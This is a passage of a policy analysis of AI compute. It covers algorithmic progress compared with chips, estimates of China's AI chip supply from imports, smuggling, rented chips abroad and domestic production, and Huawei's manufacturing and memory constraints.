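In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published loss figures for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that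 number in any single run.

Ho and colleagues' estimates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. They estimate that if compute had stayed constant, better algorithms would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55.

At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A large state could set aside that many, so a single training run of this size is within China's reach. Anthropic says that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less compute than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so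 other companies may need larger runs. Anthropic also wants regulators to lower their compute thresholds to 10²⁵ operations, and the disclosure supports its case.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the reasons lie outside the main training run:

- Researchers test new ideas on trial models before committing to a large run. Small trials can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."
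- In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a great many attempts at each task. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this purpose. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into this later stage on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.
- Developers use existing models to write or clean up training data, and the chips that do this are unavailable for other work.
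- Serving customers brings in the money for more chips, but it occupies the chips a company already has. A company short of chips has to turn customers away or slow its research.

A fifth use, running AI agents as researchers, is growing quickly. In November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

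METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than half, because a company whose researchers work faster with AI has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a developer with as many researchers as the leader but a seventh of the research compute would improve its algorithms at about 42% of the leader's speed. It would need about five times as many researchers to keep up. If it could not borrow from others, the compute it needed would fall about 2.1-fold a year instead of sixfold. The 8-month delay in the earlier example would become about 13 months, and the 13-month delay would become 31.

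The exponents are rough, and no real developer is so isolated, but the calculation shows why the assumption of shared algorithms matters so much. It probably also understates how important chips will become, because AI agents can do research labour and they run on chips. If agents did all the research, a developer with a seventh of the leader's chips would have a seventh of the labour and a seventh of the compute for experiments, so its algorithms would improve at a seventh of the leader's speed.

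### Does algorithmic progress itself depend on compute?

Some algorithmic improvements work equally well at every scale, while others help more as training runs grow. A developer with few chips may be unable to discover the second kind, or may gain little from copying it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this distinction as one of the main issues in the debate over how far AI could improve through software alone.

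Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models with older and newer methods at several sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token after another. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that the move to transformers and Hoffmann's rebalancing of parameters and data account for 91% of all efficiency gains when the results are extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ operations. The many smaller improvements they tested accounted for less than 10%.

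If that is right, much of the apparent improvement in algorithms actually comes from using more chips. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, though, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not measure gains from better data or from training after pretraining. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute barely grew, which is hard to explain if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

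Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many improvements depend on scale but expects this to slow software progress only a little, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and compute grows too little in that time to distort the measurement much. This argument concerns companies already working at large scale. A developer that has never had enough chips for a large run is in a worse position, because an improvement that works at large scale may look useless in its small trials.

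Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the same evidence as a moderate reason to think that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless compute is limited too. For example, keeping research papers secret would do little to hold back a rival that could scale up methods it already had.

Better data may offer a way around the shortage. Patel and Han trained models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in every combination. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models only 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they raised efficiency about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than the sixfold estimate, perhaps because the runs were about 330,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3's and included no reinforcement learning.

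A developer with few chips can use a public dataset as easily as anyone else, and can use small models to test ways of filtering it. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by letting developers train on far more chips without the run breaking down, which doesn't help a developer who lacks the chips.

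## How much computing power do rival states have, and how do they get it?

The delay estimates above put US AI compute at about seven times China's, but that ratio depends on which chips count as China's. Published figures for China's share of world compute range from about 5%, which includes only chips that Chinese companies bought openly, to about 14%, which also includes smuggled chips and chips that those companies rent in other countries.

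### Three totals for China

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, counting chips in the country where they end up. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. China's share of the world's AI chips by number is higher, at about 18%, because it relies more on weaker chips. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

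A second estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), put the Chinese share of ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counted Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies had bought, but left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data at the end of April. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so even OpenAI and Anthropic have very little compute on this measure.

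In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that China can use a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

The three totals are fairly consistent once they cover the same chips. The table starts with chips bought openly and adds the other groups one at a time, using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for smaller Chinese chipmakers and for renting. Epoch AI's numbers imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025.

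| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought openly | 1.2 million | 5.5% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 8.5% |
| Also chips from smaller Chinese makers | 2.1 million | 9.4% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 3.1 million | 14% |

The third row is close to the customs-based figure of 10%, although the customs count runs into 2026 and part of the match may be luck. The delay depends on which row is used. If each year algorithms improve sixfold and China's compute triples, the earlier formula gives a delay of about 11 months for a Chinese share of 5.5%, and about 7 months for 14%.

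ChinaTalk also checked its total against demand. In the second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Corvino assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises this to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment, and multiplied the sum by five to get 2.8 million.

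The match with Zakaria's total is weaker support than it looks. The last step seems to count some idle chips twice, since the 55% assumption had already allowed for them. Applying the 20% only to chips at work, about 270,000 on average, gives about 1.4 million. Even Corvino's own method gives 1.9 million if the share at work is 30%, and 5.6 million if it is 10%.

A reader of Zakaria's article cited a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s; if it refers to 8-bit operations, about 800,000. Either number is compatible with the table's figure for chips inside China, given how uncertain the smuggled part is.

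National totals also don't show how chips are distributed among data centres. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Small, scattered sites limit training more than inference. However, China may have large sites that outsiders have missed. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

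### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk's total has four parts, with very different margins of error.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

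Legal imports are the best-documented part of the supply, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first US controls in October 2022. For the next year they bought the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the rules. After a second round of controls, they bought about 1.5 million H20s, a much weaker chip, until the US government stopped those sales in April 2025.

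The 1.5 million H20s come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, since each has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. China is therefore better supplied for running models than the totals suggest. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would be worth about 1.7 million H100s instead of 460,000.

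Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents. Nine smaller firms made the rest, led by Alibaba's chip business, T-Head. These figures come mostly from company reports and are based on advertised chip speeds.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so any estimate of the total has to start from the smuggling that others have noticed. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimated the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 in two ways, one starting from chips leaving lawful sales channels and the other from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

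The calculation for chips leaving lawful channels, which Epoch AI calls diversion, is in essence:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Juniewicz collected twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the total. Because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, Juniewicz assumed that reports are about 80% accurate overall and further discounted cases with thin evidence.

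Any estimate of how much smuggling is detected is mostly a guess. Juniewicz chose a central value of about 25%, partly because investigators uncover about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Catching a smuggler who has made many shipments exposes the earlier ones, so the detection rate may be higher than for some other illegal trades. Juniewicz's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

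A computer then drew a random value for each uncertain number, calculated the total and repeated this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

To estimate smuggling from resale, Juniewicz multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips under US export controls, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Juniewicz assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Juniewicz also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and the rest go straight to their users. The resulting median estimate was 700,000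 smuggled chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on diversion, produced the published estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The average is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting, because both sets include a few very high totals that pull the median up when combined. Averaging also narrows the range, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated. The errors are related, because five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates and both rely on the same newspapers.

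The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000, with a detection rate of about 25%, implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The table shows how the estimate changes with the detection rate if 130,000 arrived and if all 282,000 did.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
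|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

In the middle column, smuggled chips would make up about half of the compute inside China if the detection rate were 10%, and about an eighth if it were 80%. Nobody has the evidence to say where in this range the true figure falls.

Other researchers have published similar numbers, but their work overlaps. In a 2025 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, perhaps 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Juniewicz used much of their resale method, and Zakaria extended their estimate into 2025. A single case can also change these totals considerably. The news about Supermicro raised Zakaria's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

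Estimates put the number of smuggled chips at around 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). But much of the trade has been in lots of dozens to a few thousand chips. Nvidia also does not service smuggled chips, and Zakaria thinks it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, so their owners may struggle to build large training clusters.

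### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

US prosecutors have charged a co-founder and other employees of Supermicro, the American server maker, over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. They allege that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room for so many, and that most of them continued to China. In the indictment, they give a specific value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which was $510 million. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations in its database, and counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

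A rough check on electricity supports the prosecutors. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the servers bought by a Bangkok firm would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. US officials suspect that some of the missing 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

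Nvidia later announced that it had visited more warehouses and accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not publish the number it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has lobbied to sell more to China and has an interest in showing that its customers obey the rules. If Nvidia's second count is right, Epoch AI's list of alleged chips shrinks by about two-fifths. Juniewicz had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

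Some banned chips have reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan documents, reviewed by Bloomberg News, in which two Chinese firms listed Blackwell servers at a data centre in Shanghai. One gave the serial number of a complete 72-chip rack. The site has links to Megaspeed and to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Two people who know Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be around half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025, though her network may overlap with cases already on Epoch's list.

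Smuggled chips also seem to reach companies that train frontier models. According to financing documents that Bloomberg reported, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Researchers who look for individual chips in public records find very few. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the value of smuggling. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the flow of chips, but the difference shows how heavily the large totals depend on two or three big cases.

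### What trade records add

Analysts can look for smuggling in trade statistics without relying on investigators. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have more reason to disguise goods when they leave Malaysia than when they enter China, where selling them is legal.

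The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at $18,000 to $25,000 each, the price range implied by the larger cases in Epoch AI's database. That is about a quarter of the estimated total of 660,000, a plausible share to have passed through one country, so the trade data are consistent with that estimate but don't prove it. Ordinary servers and differences in bookkeeping could explain some of the gap.

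Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 its authorities stopped $12.2 million worth of falsely described servers in transit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The government says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped.

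SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, makes the much larger claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The firm sells the detailed data behind this figure to subscribers, so it benefits from the attention, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

Some of the published evidence of chip smuggling is weak. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but the two governments count differently. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia creates a mismatch even if the sale is legal. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no export licence.

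Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. The increase came in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues value this trade at at least $11 billion for the year.

It is uncertain how many chips 1.5 gigawatts represents, because the figure could cover the chips alone or the whole data centre, which uses about twice as much power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted it to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes a kilowatt per chip and no power for cooling or other equipment. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres full of H100s, it means about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If it covers only chips, all of them Blackwells, it means more than three million. Even the lower figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate,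 although it includes most of a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate does not.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad legally if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company had its headquarters in China. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access gives China 1.03 million H100-equivalents, which would make it the country's largest single source of compute, but this is also the least certain of its estimates. Zakaria added up known projects, allowed for undiscovered ones and ran another simulation. The most important project is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would disclose it.

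*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range. The lower figure, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure, about nine million, is a ceiling on the supply available for anyone to rent. It is what remains of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 after subtracting chips whose owners don't rent them out, chips sold to China and chips that American AI developers use. Most of the remaining chips have other customers, and King thinks the real number is probably close to 670,000.

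The delay in sending data over long distances hardly matters for training on rented chips, because only the links inside the cluster need to be fast. A reader made this point in reply to Zakaria, who doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The reader suggested that China's limits on sending its citizens' data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

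The owner of rented compute can also cut off access, a risk that smuggled chips don't carry. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The estimates above all predate these changes.

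Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's figures give 52%, and combining Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with King's lower limit gives about 49%. The agreement partly reflects shared sources, and Grunewald, King and Zakaria are all American-published analysts writing for readers who are debating tighter controls. But even if all the estimates overstate the amounts of smuggled and rented compute by a third, those routes still supply well over a third of China's total.

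### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Early in 2026 Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the central figure is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The US government had just agreed to license sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, and Grunewald expected H200s to supply most of the new compute.

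| Source | Forecast for 2026, in H100-equivalents | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | About 40,000 had entered the mainland |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | Epoch AI expects 880,000 for the year |
| Smuggled chips and chips made abroad through front companies | 120,000 | Perhaps 300,000 to 600,000, if the $11 billion of trade was mostly AI servers |

The forecast for H200s was about twelve times too high, although the chips exist. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026. Beijing had allowed several large internet companies to have about 10,000 each but had not approved large-scale imports. It had also restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, after Washington lifted its own ban. Since then, China's government has thus done more than American licensing to limit legal imports,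 presumably to protect demand for Chinese chips.

Grunewald also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back more than it seems to have. The errors partly cancel out. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, China will have acquired at least 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, above the central forecast but within its range. The table's range for smuggled chips is rougher than the other figures because it depends on what share of the trade was AI servers and what buyers paid.

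### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Researchers have published far less about the chips of Russia, Iran and North Korea than about China's. All countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's computing power, and most of that belongs to rich countries in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no chipmaker comparable to Huawei and are all subject to US export controls, so they depend on smuggling and renting advanced chips.

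The best evidence concerns Russia. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also describes smuggling of American technology to Russia. However, the companies' advertisements don't prove that they have sold any chips, and neither source gives a reliable count of deliveries.

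Single orders of chips smuggled into China are known to have reached 2,000 to 5,000 chips. An order that size would give Russia or Iran enough hardware to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, if it also had the engineers, the data and a suitable data centre. Smugglers may charge up to twice the normal price, so the chips could cost about $140 million. North Korea could afford that only by cutting other spending, but all three countries could obtain the few dozen chips needed to run a downloaded model.

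A cluster of 100,000 chips, large enough to train a modern frontier model, would cost billions of dollars and draw more than 125 megawatts. A purchase that large would be very hard to hide from Nvidia, its server makers or the countries the chips passed through. Small purchases are much harder to spot. An undetected cluster of a few hundred chips in Russia or Iran would make no visible difference to any of the world totals, but it could run many copies of the best open-weight models.

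## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

Chinese factories supplied about a third of the computing power that China could use at the end of 2025. Foreign governments can't cut off that part by stopping shipments of finished chips, though they can restrict the machines and memory that go into making them. Its size depends on two numbers:

computing power produced = number of chips × performance per chip

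Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, but it trails Nvidia in both the performance of its chips and the number it makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Old lithography machines limit the performance of each chip, and a shortage of memory limits how many Huawei can make.

### How good Huawei's chips are

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

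| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 5,000 |
| 4-bit operations per second, trillions | 2,000 | 2,000 | not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as a chip Nvidia first shipped four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is five to seven times as fast as the 950DT. The 950DT comes closer to the B300 on memory speed, which matters most when a model is writing text. Epoch AI guesses that it will cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300. Per dollar, the two chips would then offer the same memory speed, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic.

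Huawei's chips also seem to lag further behind Nvidia's in use than their rated speeds suggest. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the older Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 79% of the H100's. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

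### Why SMIC cannot print smaller transistors

Smaller transistors let a chipmaker fit more computing power onto a chip. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses, so it uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength about 14 times as long. This means it has to build up each fine pattern in several passes, and every extra pass adds time, cost and a chance of error.

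Epoch AI expects this method to take SMIC no further than a "5-nanometre" process before 2030. These names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead through 2030.

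Huawei's engineers are good enough to compete. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire said that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip. TSMC manufactured the chip until US rules ended that arrangement.

The Ascend 950 is actually weaker on paper than the 910C. McGuire thinks this may show that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI points to a deliberate trade-off: the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one:

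share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the formula implies that 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer. Each 950 has 64% of the 910C's rated performance, but a wafer of 950 dies would provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. The 70% is only an illustration, because SMIC does not publish its defect rate. The smaller die looks like a sensible response to a poor process. It also partly supports McGuire's suspicion, since a chipmaker with good yields would have less need to shrink its dies.

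### Bigger packages, linked chips and stacked logic

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. That is possible, but larger dies have more defects, and when a large package fails, the maker loses everything in it. Nvidia's packages are growing too. Epoch AI expects the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

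Huawei has also brought forward the planned launch of its 960DT chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead per chip will reach 17.5-fold in 2027, but it compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, the lead would be about ninefold.

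Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) accepted that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips with 6.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia system due at about the same time. Huawei's system has about 114 times as many chips, so each Nvidia chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

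Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips has to use shared links, which can get congested. This arrangement may suit mixture-of-experts models, because their many parts can sit on different chips and exchange mostly tiny messages. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the arrangement handles other work.

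Linking chips also does not increase their number. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems with up to 384 910C chips each, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped systems to more than 370 customers. If these are the same systems, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, which is plenty to run models but far too few to train a frontier model.

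In the longer term, Huawei is relying on stacking two or more layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. It started with a phone chip, for which it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. AI chips are much harder to stack because they produce far more heat and because both layers have to work, which is less likely with larger dies. At the defect rate above, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

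### Why memory is the tightest limit

SMIC already has the capacity to make many more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would supply millions of dies, and that SMIC's most advanced lines would produce 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. In trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

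HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to connect the stacked memory dies with tiny vertical wires. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts China's CXMT three to four years behind the South Korean and American makers.

Until 2026, Huawei got around both problems with foreign parts. It used a front company to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US limits on it took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped seven million of these in the month after the limits were announced and before they were enforced. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

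Epoch AI worked out how much of this was left for 2026:

- Huawei received about 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million GB at 16 GB a stack.
- Its earlier chips used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in the fifth of packages that failed.
- The remaining 45 million GB would supply 350,000 910Cs at 128 GB each, of which 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI then added 150,000 chips, because smuggled memory had probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

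Huawei also designed the 950PR to work without scarce HBM. A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, and then writes the answer, rereading its weights for each token. The 950PR is for the first stage, where slower memory matters less. Xu described the chip's memory as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities, and its published speeds match those of foreign rivals, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

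### Adding up Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million chips from these memory supplies.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
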